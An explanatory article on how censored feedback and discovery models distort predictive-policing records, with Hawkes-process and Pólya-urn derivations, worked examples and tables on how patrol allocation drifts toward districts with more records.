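# Censored Feedback in Predictive Policing and Resource Allocation

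## Predictive policing and the records it learns from

Predictive policing uses statistical software to forecast crime so that police can act before it happens. In the place-based form, the software ranks small areas of a city by the amount of crime it forecasts for the next shift or day, and officers patrol the highest-ranked areas. The practice grew out of hot spots policing, which is based on the finding that crime clusters on a small number of blocks. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview from a US think tank, dates the term to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on data-driven forecasts.

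The best-known product is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed and released in 2011. Reporters from two US news sites later found PredPol forecasts on an unsecured server. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) counted more than 5.9 million forecasts, sent to 38 law enforcement agencies between 2018 and 2021. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that the company was closing and that its customers were moving to patrol software from another firm, SoundThinking.

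Other systems score people. Chicago's police kept a "heat list" of residents whom an algorithm rated likely to shoot someone or be shot. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, listed people it expected to offend, and The Markup (2021), citing a newspaper investigation, reported that deputies visited them more than 12,500 times. The EU's AI Act treats such systems more severely than place-based ones, banning software that forecasts criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. The discussion below mainly concerns place-based systems, which divide patrols among districts. The number of patrols in a district limits what officers can find there.

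### From yesterday's records to today's patrols

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) described the daily routine in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Police staff entered each new report of a burglary, a car theft or a theft from a vehicle into the department's records system. Once an hour, a program copied the date, time, address and crime type to a remote server. The server held a map of each division, divided into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block. At 4 a.m. each day, it re-estimated the model on the previous 365 days of records and gave every square a score. The twenty squares with the highest scores became the forecast for a shift.

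Commanders printed the forecast as a map with a list of the nearest cross streets and handed it out at roll call. Officers had instructions to "get in the box" whenever they had time, and they chose what to do there. Visits averaged twenty minutes. Any new crime of the chosen types that was recorded, inside or outside the boxes, went into the data for the next morning's forecast.

The commercial product worked in much the same way, with boxes of 500 by 500 feet. Each department set up an automatic feed of its crime reports and picked the crimes it wanted forecasts for. The Markup found that the algorithm used only the date, time, location and type of past incidents.

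### The self-exciting model

The scores come from a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events nearby. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks, and statisticians call them Hawkes processes. In 2011 Mohler, Short and colleagues applied the idea to burglary in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, since a burglary raises the risk of another at the same house and at houses nearby. They fitted the model to 5,376 reported burglaries in the San Fernando Valley. They estimated that about 13 percent were aftershocks of an earlier burglary, and that about 63 percent of those aftershocks occurred at the same house.

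In the version that ran in Los Angeles, the rate in square $n$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_n^i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_n^i)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\lambda_n(t)$ is the forecast number of events per day in square $n$ at time $t$. The software ranks the squares by it.
- $\mu_n$ is the background rate of the square. It stays constant over time and is high where the past year's records show many events.
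- $t_n^i$ is the time of the $i$-th past event in the square. The sum runs over every event before $t$.
- $\theta$ is the average number of further events that one event sets off directly. As long as it is below 1, a chain of aftershocks dies out.
- $\omega$ is the speed at which the effect of an event fades. The average delay between an event and one that it sets off is $1/\omega$.
- $e$ is the constant 2.718…, the base of exponential decay.

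In a hypothetical example, a square has a background rate of 0.02 events per day, or one every fifty days, with $\theta$ equal to 0.3 and $\omega$ equal to 0.1 per day. A burglary today raises the rate by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, from 0.02 to 0.05. This increase shrinks to about 0.015 after a week and 0.0015 after a month. Over all future time, it adds up to 0.3 expected events, which is the value of $\theta$.

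Nobody can observe whether a given burglary was a background event or an aftershock, so the software estimates this along with the model's parameters. It starts with a guess at the parameters. For each event, it computes the probability that the event belonged to the background, which is $\mu_n$ divided by $\lambda_n$ at that moment, and divides the remaining probability among the earlier events in the same square in proportion to how much each was still contributing to $\lambda_n$. It then uses these probabilities as fractional counts to update the parameters. The sum of the background probabilities in a square, divided by the length of the window, gives a new $\mu_n$. The sum of the aftershock probabilities across all squares, divided by the total number of events, gives a new $\theta$, and the average delay, weighted by the same probabilities, gives a new $\omega$. The software repeats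 these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

Because the background rate draws on a year of records, the ranking changes slowly. In one Los Angeles division, Mohler and colleagues found that 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day and 62 percent were still there after thirty days. For boxes that a human analyst placed, the figures were 27 and 3 percent.

Every number in the formula comes from recorded events. The designers could have added census data or the locations of places that attract crime, but they chose to estimate long-term risk from the events alone. A square with no recorded events in the past year therefore has a background rate of zero and no recent events to raise it, so its forecast is zero however many offences took place there. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that PredPol predicts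 where police will record incidents rather than where crime will happen.

The difference does harm mainly because the share of offences that reaches the records varies from place to place. If the share were the same everywhere, the ranking of the squares would stay roughly the same. Statisticians are still working on this problem. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025), for example, adapts the same family of models to records with gaps.

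### Discovered and reported incidents

Police records contain discovered incidents, which officers observe themselves, and reported incidents, which the public brings to them. If a patrol officer sees a man selling drugs on a corner and arrests him, the incident is recorded only because the officer was there. If a woman comes home to a forced door and calls the police, the incident is recorded wherever officers were patrolling that day. Ensign and colleagues separate the two because discovered incidents depend on where the forecast sent officers, so the software's output affects its next input. Reported incidents do not depend on the forecast in this way.

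PredPol's defenders rely on this distinction. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist whose research went into the product, has written with colleagues that most place-based algorithms use crimes reported mainly by the public, such as robbery, burglary and assault. They argue that any feedback in such a system would direct police toward places where residents are calling for help. The philosopher Duncan Purves, who quotes the passage in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, thinks this reply is enough to leave the charge of racial bias unproven. His clearest example is car theft. The owner usually discovers the loss after the thief has gone, so the thief's race cannot affect the decision to report it.

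The reply is persuasive for burglary and car theft, but weaker as a description of what departments fed into the software. Experts and police told The Markup that the automatic feeds included incidents from officers as well as from the public. The company told clients to leave out offences "without clear victimization that can include officer discretion", such as drug crimes. Four places forecast drug crimes anyway: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California.

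Reported incidents are also incomplete. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics found that victims reported only 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to the police in 2020. It has repeatedly found that White victims of violent crime are less likely to report than Black or Latino victims. People earning $50,000 or more a year reported crimes 12 percent less often than people earning $25,000 or less. In a survey Purves cites, however, White Americans were more likely than Black or Hispanic Americans to say they would definitely report a violent crime they had witnessed. The Bureau's figures are the better guide to what ends up in a police database because they cover what victims did rather than what people expect they would do.

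*FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), responds to the objection that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests. It says that people's willingness to call the police differs between neighbourhoods, as does police attention, and that both differences affect the data. However, moving patrols changes the number of drug arrests at once, while it does not by itself change how many burglary victims report the crime.

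### Censored feedback

Suppose a district has five officers on duty, and each can deal with one offence per shift. If the record shows five offences at the end of the shift, there may have been five or fifty. The police would learn more from a record of three, because two officers would have had time to spare. Three would then be the full number, assuming that officers with time to spare miss nothing. How realistic that assumption is depends on how patrols turn offences into records. If the district had no officers, the number of discovered incidents would be zero however many offences occurred.

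*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) calls the count of five a censored observation, because the number of officers capped the count and the true number of offences may be higher. The count of three is uncensored. Feedback is censored when it includes the offences that an allocation found but not those it missed.

Comparisons between districts are the most distorted. Suppose one district has fifty offences and five officers, another has ten offences and ten officers, and each officer records one offence. The records will show five offences in the first district and ten in the second. A program that treats these records as crime counts will rate the second district as having twice as much crime as the first, when the first has five times as many offences.

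Collecting more records with the same number of officers does not help, either. If five officers record five offences on each of a hundred shifts, the records show that at least five offences occurred each time, but how many more occurred is as uncertain as it was after the first shift. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) make the same point about shops in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*. If a shop's stock has always stayed below some level that demand can exceed, more such sales records cannot remove the worst-case error in its orders, because patterns of demand that differ only above that level produce identical records.

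Much of the theory comes from retail. In the newsvendor problem, a standard model in operations research, a seller must decide how many newspapers to order before knowing the demand. The seller loses money on unsold newspapers and on customers who leave without one. Recorded sales equal the smaller of demand and stock. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) gives the extreme case of a seller who has always stocked zero and so has never observed any demand. A police force is in the same position in a district it does not patrol.

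A second source is share trading. *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem* (Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues, 2012) studies traders who split a large order among several dark pools, which are exchanges that publish little about the orders waiting on them. If a trader sends 1,000 shares to one pool and all of them sell, the trader learns that the pool could take at least 1,000, but not whether it would have taken 10,000. This problem is closer to policing than the newsvendor's, who can order more papers after selling out. The trader has a fixed number of shares and can send more to one pool only by sending fewer to another, and a police chief has the same constraint with officers. Elzayn and colleagues based their model on the trading one, replacing shares with officers and pools with districts.

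The analogy is imperfect because a visible patrol may deter offenders, whereas a full shelf does not deter customers. *Sequential Decision Problems with Weak Feedback* (2022) therefore treats patrols against opportunistic crime as censored in the opposite direction. On its account, a shift without an offence may mean that the patrol worked or that nobody had meant to offend, and the record does not show which.

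The same problem arises wherever a decision to inspect something, or to take a chance on someone, determines what the decision-maker learns. A tax agency finds understated income in the returns it audits, and rangers find snares along the routes they walk. A lender learns who repays from the people it lent to. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) describes the general case, in which an institution knows every applicant's score but learns the outcome only for those above its cut-off. Ensign and colleagues note that parole boards face the same problem as lenders, since only released prisoners can show whether they will reoffend.

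In enforcement, a later check can still find a false tax return or a snare off the rangers' route, because these exist whether or not anyone has found them. Lending and parole lack this advantage. A refused loan, for example, has no repayment record to find.

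## How patrols turn offences into records

Officers may miss offences even when they have time to spare at the end of a shift. Researchers use a discovery model to describe how patrols find offences. The model is an assumed rule for calculating the number of offences found from the number of patrols sent and the number of offences that occurred. The same record can imply very different amounts of crime under different rules.

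### Four discovery models

Under capped discovery, which Elzayn and colleagues call the precision model, officers find every offence until they run out of capacity, as in the earlier example of five officers who could each deal with one offence. With $v$ such officers and $c$ offences, the number found is

$$\min(v,c)$$

The rule suits work in which officers spot offences easily and spend most of their time processing them, such as ticketing cars on a street full of illegal parking. It fits concealed offences badly. Elzayn and colleagues present the rule as an extreme case, in which police conducting stop-and-frisk searches know exactly who is carrying contraband and stop only those people.

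At the opposite extreme, officers have no idea who is offending. Suppose they stop $v$ different people at random in a district of $m$ residents, $c$ of whom are carrying contraband. The expected number of finds is

$$v\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

If 100 of 1,000 residents are carriers, police who stop 50 residents at random find five carriers on average. Each carrier's discovery probability is $v/m$, here 5 percent, regardless of how many other carriers there are. Equalising discovery probabilities across districts therefore requires officers in proportion to population, whereas under capped discovery the probabilities depend on how much crime each district has. Random stops reasonably describe a checkpoint where police breath-test every tenth driver. Most patrols should do better than chance, because officers can see and hear some offences.

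Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, gave every officer a separate chance of noticing each offence. If that chance is $p$ and $k$ patrols work in the district, all of them miss a given offence with probability $(1-p)^k$. At least one of them finds it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives the expected number of finds. Each extra patrol adds less than the one before, because some of the offences it comes across are already on record. The rule treats each patrol's chances as independent, so it suits patrols that move around separately and happen upon offences, as well as patrols that stop people at random without coordinating. If each patrol stops 50 of 1,000 residents without knowing whom the others have stopped, each carrier has a 5 percent chance of being stopped by any given patrol.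 In their simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues set $p$ at 0.5, a value they chose rather than measured. At that value, one officer finds half the offences in a neighbourhood and four find 94 percent.

Verma, Rajkumar and colleagues (2019), in *Censored Semi-Bandits*, modelled patrols that prevent crime. Each location has a threshold $\theta$, and the police do not know it. If the police presence $a$ is below the threshold, it has no effect, and every offence that people were going to commit takes place and enters the records. At or above the threshold, the offenders give up:

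$$\text{recorded offences}=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } a<\theta\\ 0 & \text{if } a\ge\theta\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the number of offences that would occur without police. Verma and colleagues give the example of a mugger who picks a deserted street and drops the plan if an officer is nearby. A patrol car that passes once a night may not deter any muggings, while an officer posted on the corner may stop them all. Real offenders probably respond more gradually, but modelling this with a smooth curve makes the mathematics of learning the threshold harder.

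### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose districts A and B each have 100 offences a week. The police send nine patrols to A and one to B, and each patrol finds each offence with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The expected records are

$$\text{A: }100\times(1-0.95^9)\approx 37\qquad\text{B: }100\times 0.05=5$$

An analyst who reads these records as crime counts will conclude that A has about seven times as much crime as B. This is a little lower than the nine-to-one ratio of patrols because patrols in A sometimes find the same offence.

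The size of the distortion depends on $p$. With the Baltimore value of 0.5, A would have almost 100 records and B would have 50, so A would look only twice as criminal. As $p$ approaches zero, the ratio rises towards nine. Unequal patrols therefore distort the records most for offences that are hard to find.

The other discovery models give different records for the same two districts:

| Discovery model | Added assumption | Expected records in A | Expected records in B |
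|---|---|---|---|
| Capped discovery | Each patrol can deal with one offence | 9 | 1 |
| Random stops | Each district has 1,000 residents, 100 of them offenders, and each patrol stops 50 people whom no other patrol stops | 45 | 5 |
| Independent chances | Each patrol finds each offence with probability 0.05 | 37 | 5 |
| Threshold | Five patrols are enough to deter everyone | 0 | 100 |

Under the threshold model, the distortion is reversed, and B looks like the dangerous district. A's empty record is accurate, since nobody committed an offence there that week, but nobody could tell from it that 100 offences would follow if the patrols left.

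### Why records cannot separate crime from detection

The 37 records in A fit equally well with 100 offences and a discovery probability of 37 percent, or with 370 offences and a discovery probability of 10 percent. Any true count $c$ of 37 or more gives 37 expected records if the discovery probability is $37/c$, so the average number of records determines only the product of the true count and the discovery probability.

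As with capped counts, more weeks of data do not help. Suppose the weekly number of offences follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and the police find each offence with probability $d$. To get the probability of exactly $r$ records, add up the ways in which $c$ offences can occur and the police can find $r$ of them:

$$P(r)=\sum_{c\ge r}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c!}{r!\,(c-r)!}\,d^r(1-d)^{c-r}$$

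The $c!$ terms cancel. Writing $j$ for the number of missed offences, $c-r$, gives

$$P(r)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}(\lambda d)^r}{r!}\sum_{j\ge 0}\frac{(\lambda(1-d))^j}{j!}=\frac{e^{-\lambda d}(\lambda d)^r}{r!}$$

The last step holds because the sum equals $e^{\lambda(1-d)}$. The result is again a Poisson distribution, with mean $\lambda d$, so it depends on $\lambda$ and $d$ only through their product. A district with a mean of 100 offences and a discovery probability of 37 percent therefore has the same chance of producing any given number of records as a district with a mean of 370 offences and a discovery probability of 10 percent. No statistical method can tell the two districts apart from their records, however many weeks the records cover.

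An analyst would need to know how much crime varies from week to week before inferring anything from the scatter of the records. If exactly the same number of offences occurred every week, the scatter would help a little, because the variance of the records would be about 23 with 100 offences and about 33 with 370.

Comparing a district with similar ones does not remove the ambiguity either, because a district may stand out for unusual crime or for unusual detection. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that groups areas by patterns in their crime records and looks for areas that diverge from their peers. According to the paper, finding such a divergence is not the same as estimating missing crime.

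Information from outside the police can break the tie. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, used US surveys to estimate the share of offences that lead to an arrest. For drug offences and drunk driving, they relied on people who admitted the offence in an anonymous national survey, and calculated how many of them the police had arrested. They then applied

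$$\text{offences}=\frac{\text{arrests}}{\text{arrest rate}}$$

If a survey showed that 37 percent of offences in district A reach the records, 37 records would give an estimate of 100 offences. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the survey. People may conceal offences from a survey, and Zilka and colleagues had to apply national rates to arrest records from a single county in Texas. Errors matter most when the rate is low, as it is for drug use. If the true rate is 1 percent and the survey gives 2 percent, the estimate is half what it should be.

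### What varying the patrols adds

The police can also learn about detection by changing the number of patrols. Under independent chances, one patrol yields $cp$ records on average, and two yield

$$c\left(1-(1-p)^2\right)=cp\,(2-p)$$

Dividing the second figure by the first removes $c$ and leaves $2-p$. In district B, one patrol yields 5 records and two yield 9.75. The ratio is 1.95, so $p$ is 0.05 and the true count is $5/0.05=100$. The second patrol adds only 4.75 records because it finds 5 percent of all offences, including 5 percent of the 5 already recorded, or 0.25.

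The estimated number of offences depends on this small shortfall. A ratio of 1.90 would imply 50 offences, and a ratio of 1.99 would imply 500. The ratio approaches 2 when $p$ is tiny and the true count is enormous. If weekly records follow a Poisson distribution, the police would need about 1,800 weeks at each patrol level, or some 70 years in all, to distinguish a ratio of 1.95 from 2 with a margin of two standard errors.

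A larger change in patrols is far more informative. With nine patrols instead of one, the expected ratio is 7.4, compared with 9 if $p$ were close to zero. About 20 weeks at each patrol level are enough to tell the two ratios apart.

How the number of records changes as patrols increase also helps show which discovery model applies. Records rise in a straight line under random stops and flatten gradually under independent chances. Under capped discovery, they rise until every offence is on record and then level off. Under the threshold model, they stay level and then drop to zero.

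### How the calculation goes wrong

The calculation requires that patrols find offences independently, with the same probability for every offence. O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, tested a closely related calculation in a Cambodian wildlife reserve, where they knew the true count. Teams that included local people with hunting experience planted 115 harmless replica snares, counting a line of snares as one, across 22 one-square-kilometre plots. Two other teams then searched each plot separately and left whatever they found in place.

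The first searches found 21 snares and the second found 25, with 11 in common. If the searches had been independent, the overlap would have been about five. The first searches found 11 of the second's 25 snares, or 44 percent, so an analyst who assumed independence would conclude that they had found 44 percent of all snares. That gives a total of about 48, less than half the true number. Both statistical models that O'Kelly and colleagues fitted also overestimated detection and underestimated the number of snares. The researchers suggest that the teams had similar ideas about where to set snares and where to look for them. The sample was small, but the same error could easily occur with police patrols that all watch the same corner.

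Offences that differ in visibility cause a similar error. Suppose half of the 100 offences in B take place on the street, where each patrol finds them with probability 0.10, and half take place indoors, where no number of patrols would find them. One patrol still yields 5 records, but two yield 9.5. The ratio of 1.9 gives an estimate of 50 offences, which is correct for the street but omits every indoor offence.

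The calculation also assumes that patrols do not affect the amount of crime. If a second patrol in B deters 10 percent of the offences, the two patrols find 9.75 percent of the remaining 90, or about 8.8. The ratio falls to about 1.76, and the estimated count falls to about 20. A modest deterrent effect has made the estimate miss four-fifths of the crime, even though both records look plausible. Large changes in patrols, such as going from one to nine, make the statistics easier, but their use is limited because offenders are more likely to notice them.

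Finally, the weeks with extra patrols must otherwise be like the weeks without them. If the police add the second patrol when they expect trouble, and offences are 2 percent higher in those weeks, the estimate rises from 100 to about 450. If offences are 3 percent higher, the ratio exceeds 2 and the formula gives a negative probability, so the error is at least visible. Predictive software adds patrols where it forecasts more crime, so its normal use does not meet this condition. To meet it, a force would have to vary some patrols at random.

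### Why equal patrols find unequal shares

The examples so far use the same $p$ in both districts, but in practice $p$ can differ even where patrol numbers are equal. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that police might come close to capped discovery with one group and close to random stops with another, but leave that case to later research.

Part of the difference comes from what officers can see. An officer driving past can see a drug sale on a corner but not one in a flat, so a district where people deal outdoors will produce more records from the same amount of crime. The direction of such effects can be hard to guess. O'Kelly and colleagues found that each search detected 26 percent of the snares in dense evergreen forest and 15 percent in open mixed forest, although they had expected evergreen forest to hide snares better. Their explanation is that difficult terrain forced the people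 setting snares and the people searching for them onto the same paths.

Officers also decide whether to respond to an offence with an arrest, a fine or an informal warning, which usually leaves no record. Police make similar decisions about incidents that people report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024) cites research from Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents.

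Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, separated the time officers spend in a neighbourhood from what they do there. They used anonymous location data from 2017 to find phones that travelled from a home to a police station, around the city, back to the station and home again. This gave them the movements of 9,557 likely patrol officers in 21 large US cities. In the six cities that also published the locations of arrests, neighbourhoods with more Black residents had more arrests, even after adjusting for income, education, population and homicides. Extra police time accounted for about 55 percent of this gap, and more arrests per hour of police time accounted for the rest.

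The 45 percent figure shows that equal patrols would not have produced equal records, but not why. Arrests per hour depend on both crime and detection, and Chen and colleagues list unobserved differences in offending and different standards of suspicion among the possible explanations.

Speeding allows a cleaner test because a phone can record the offence whether or not an officer sees it. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) tracked 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely to receive a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The study compared drivers rather than districts, but it is the strongest evidence here that people who commit the same offence can be caught at different rates.

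Using survey data on drug offences and drunk driving, Zilka and colleagues also found that Black and Hispanic men who had committed these offences were more likely to be arrested than White men who had. This gap affects the risk scores that courts use. Four scoring tools rated Black people 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people with similar arrest records. When Zilka and colleagues matched people on estimated offending instead, the difference grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models the problem with two groups that are equally likely to commit violence. Heavier policing gives one group more arrests and other recorded risk factors, so a score that counts those factors can produce more false alarms in that group.

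At least some of the variation between districts in Chicago's crime records probably reflects real differences in crime, not only differences in detection. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), a study of how language models judge neighbourhoods, sorted the city's recorded incidents by how much they depend on where officers go. Homicide depends on this least, since police learn of most homicides wherever they patrol, and discretionary offences depend on it most. Yet the correlation with the share of Black residents was stronger for homicide, at 0.77, than for discretionary offences, at 0.58.

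The forecast may also change what officers find. Semsar and colleagues note that officers tend to be more watchful in areas the software has flagged, an effect their simulation leaves out. US law gives officers some room to act on this watchfulness. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed them to treat an area's reputation for high crime as one of the grounds for a stop. Chen and colleagues point out that officers therefore need less suspicion of the individual.

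Suppose a forecast raises $p$ in district A from 0.05 to 0.08. The nine patrols there will then record about 53 offences instead of 37. Even if the police divide the ten patrols equally, A will have about 34 records and B about 23, although each district has 100 offences.

There is little evidence for this effect. In *The formation of suspicion*, an online experiment with police officers from two US states, the time of day and a person's race and clothing affected whether officers found a written scene suspicious, but the neighbourhood had no significant effect. The officers were a convenience sample, and reading about a neighbourhood is different from receiving a map with a box drawn around it. No study cited here has measured how a forecast changes $p$ on patrol.

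## Why patrols keep returning to the same places, and a filter that stops it

A district with more patrols produces more records, and predictive software sends patrols where the records are. Ensign and colleagues worked out the long-run effect of this feedback loop using a model from probability theory, an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so a colour becomes more likely each time it comes up. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, traces the model to Eggenberger and Pólya, who used it in 1923 to describe contagious disease.

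### One officer and two districts

In the policing version, one officer patrols either district A or district B each day. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a blue ball for every recorded incident in B. The software draws a ball at random to choose the day's district, so if 60 percent of the balls are red, the officer goes to A with probability 0.6. The software then puts the ball back, so the urn never loses balls, and adds a ball of that district's colour for each incident the officer discovers.

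Let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the average numbers of incidents the officer discovers per visit to A and to B. Ensign and colleagues assume that these equal the true crime rates and that patrols do not change the amount of crime. Let $x$ be the share of red balls, which is also the probability that the officer's next visit is to A. In their view the software works properly if each district's share of patrols matches its share of crime, so that $x$ settles at

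$$\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}$$

### Equal crime rates

Suppose first that the two districts have the same crime rate and that each discovery adds one ball. Visits without a discovery leave the urn unchanged. Since a visit to either district is equally likely to lead to a discovery, the next ball added is red with probability $x$.

Start with one ball of each colour. The probability that the first three new balls are red, red and blue, in that order, is

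$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac1{12}$$

The order red, blue, red has probability $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24$, which is also $\frac1{12}$. The denominators always run 2, 3, 4, and a change of order only shuffles the numerators. To get the probability of $k$ red balls among the first $n$ new ones, multiply the probability of one such sequence by the number of possible orders:

$$\binom{n}{k}\cdot\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

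The result does not depend on $k$. After 100 discoveries, having all 100 in district A is exactly as likely as an even split. A's long-run share of patrols is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, even though the districts are identical.

With $n_A$ red and $n_B$ blue balls at the start, the same argument gives a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$x^{\,n_A-1}(1-x)^{\,n_B-1}$$

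Its mean is $m=n_A/(n_A+n_B)$, the starting share, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(n_A+n_B+1)}$. The last two rows of the table use record counts from Oakland, California, which Ensign and colleagues also used in their simulations.

| Starting records in A and B | Average long-run patrol share of A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 29 points |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 15 points |
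| 609 and 379 | 61.6% | 1.5 points |
| 609 and 7 | 98.9% | 0.4 points |

Where the officer spends the following years depends on luck in the first weeks if the software starts with few records, and on the existing records if it starts with many. If officers once patrolled A far more heavily than B and left 609 records in A and 7 in B, the software will keep sending about 99 percent of patrols to A, even if crime in the two districts is equal. On average the imbalance does not grow, but nothing in the process corrects it. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* notes that economists call this behaviour "lock-in".

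The urn keeps every record, whereas the Los Angeles software used only those from the last 365 days. If the urn discarded old balls, the shares of two equal districts would keep drifting until one colour disappeared, and the officer would never visit that colour's district again. This could happen quickly with a handful of records in the window, but would take a very long time with hundreds.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, found a feedback loop in the kind of model that PredPol uses, even when crime rates were equal everywhere. They placed simulated crimes at random on a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was more dangerous than another. They used five days of these crimes as the model's history and then ran a policing cycle of 40 days. The data contained no bias, but some crimes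 clustered by chance, and the model followed those clusters because it was built on the assumption that one crime leads to more nearby.

### Unequal crime rates

If the rates differ at all, the long-run result no longer depends on luck or on the starting records. An average visit day adds $\lambda_A x$ red balls and $\lambda_B(1-x)$ blue ones, so the red share of the new balls is

$$\frac{\lambda_A x}{\lambda_A x+\lambda_B(1-x)}$$

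When $\lambda_A$ is larger than $\lambda_B$, A's share of new records is greater than its share of patrols, $x$, for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Suppose an officer finds an incident on 11 percent of visits to A and 10 percent of visits to B. If patrols are evenly divided, A gets 52.4 percent of the new records. Once A has 52.4 percent of the patrols, it gets 54.8 percent of the new records. At 90 percent of patrols, it gets 90.8 percent. A's share keeps rising toward 100 percent and does not level off below that.

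Renlund proves the general result. For an urn with two colours, he calculates the drift, which is the average direction in which the share moves. Here it is

$$(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)\,x(1-x)$$

The share can settle only where the drift is zero, at $x=0$ or $x=1$. Near both points the drift is positive, so it pushes the share away from 0 and towards 1. All patrols therefore end up in A with probability one, even if B starts with 609 records and A with 7. The software eventually identifies the district with more crime, but it ends up sending every patrol there even when the difference is only one percentage point. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) extends the result to more than two options.

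"Eventually" can be a very long time. Statisticians have used the same urn on purpose in clinical trials, where they want more and more patients to receive the better treatment. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, calculated how fast this happens. After $n$ draws, the share of the worse option shrinks in proportion to

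$$n^{\,\lambda_B/\lambda_A-1}$$

For rates of 10 and 11 percent, the exponent is $-1/11$, so halving B's share takes $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as many visits. At one visit a day, halving the share B had after the first year would take about two thousand more years.

Patrols shift faster when the districts' crime rates differ more. For two Oakland districts, A and B, Ensign and colleagues used rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day. If the urn starts with 609 records for A and 379 for B, A's share of patrols rises on the average path from 61.6 percent to about 66 percent after a year of daily visits, 70 percent after 1,000 visits and 80 percent after 10,000. A's true share of crime is 56.7 percent, so the error is substantial within a few years, though a complete takeover would take many lifetimes. Discarding old records speeds up the shift. With a one-year window and the same two rates,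 B's share would fall by about 40 percent a year once it was small.

The takeover also depends on finds rising in proportion to visits. This is reasonable for a single officer, but not for several patrols that can find the same offences. Suppose a force has ten patrols, each with an independent 5 percent chance of finding any given offence, and divides patrol time according to the records. If A has 11 offences for every 10 in B, A ends up with about 69 percent of patrol time. It gets all of it only if its crime rate is at least 28 percent higher than B's. With the 50 percent chance that Semsar and colleagues assumed for Baltimore, A's rate would have to be about seven times B's. At 11 offences to 10, A would then get 52.7 percent of patrol time, close to its 52.4 percent share of offences. The feedback loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that patrols rarely find.

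### Adding reported incidents

Members of the public report incidents in both districts every day, wherever the officer is. Give each discovered incident a weight of $w$ and each reported incident a weight of $1-w$, and suppose for now that reports also follow the true crime rates. The expected additions per day are then

$$\text{A: }w\lambda_A x+(1-w)\lambda_A\qquad\text{B: }w\lambda_B(1-x)+(1-w)\lambda_B$$

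The share stops moving when A's share of the additions equals $x$. Multiplying out gives

$$w(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)\,x(1-x)+(1-w)\left[\lambda_A-(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)x\right]=0$$

For the Oakland rates and equal weights of 0.5, this becomes

$$0.435x^2+2.82x-1.845=0$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.599. District A ends up with 59.9 percent of patrols, 3.2 points more than its share of crime. Rearranging the general equation shows where the excess comes from:

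$$x=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}+\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{\lambda_A-\lambda_B}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}\cdot x(1-x)$$

The first term is the true share. The second is positive whenever A has more crime and discovered incidents count at all, so reports reduce the distortion without removing it. The distortion grows quickly as reports lose weight:

| Weight of a reported incident | Weight of a discovered incident | Patrol share of A | Excess over the true 56.7% |
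|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 57.0% | 0.4 points |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 57.8% | 1.1 points |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 59.9% | 3.2 points |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 65.7% | 9.0 points |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 77.6% | 20.9 points |
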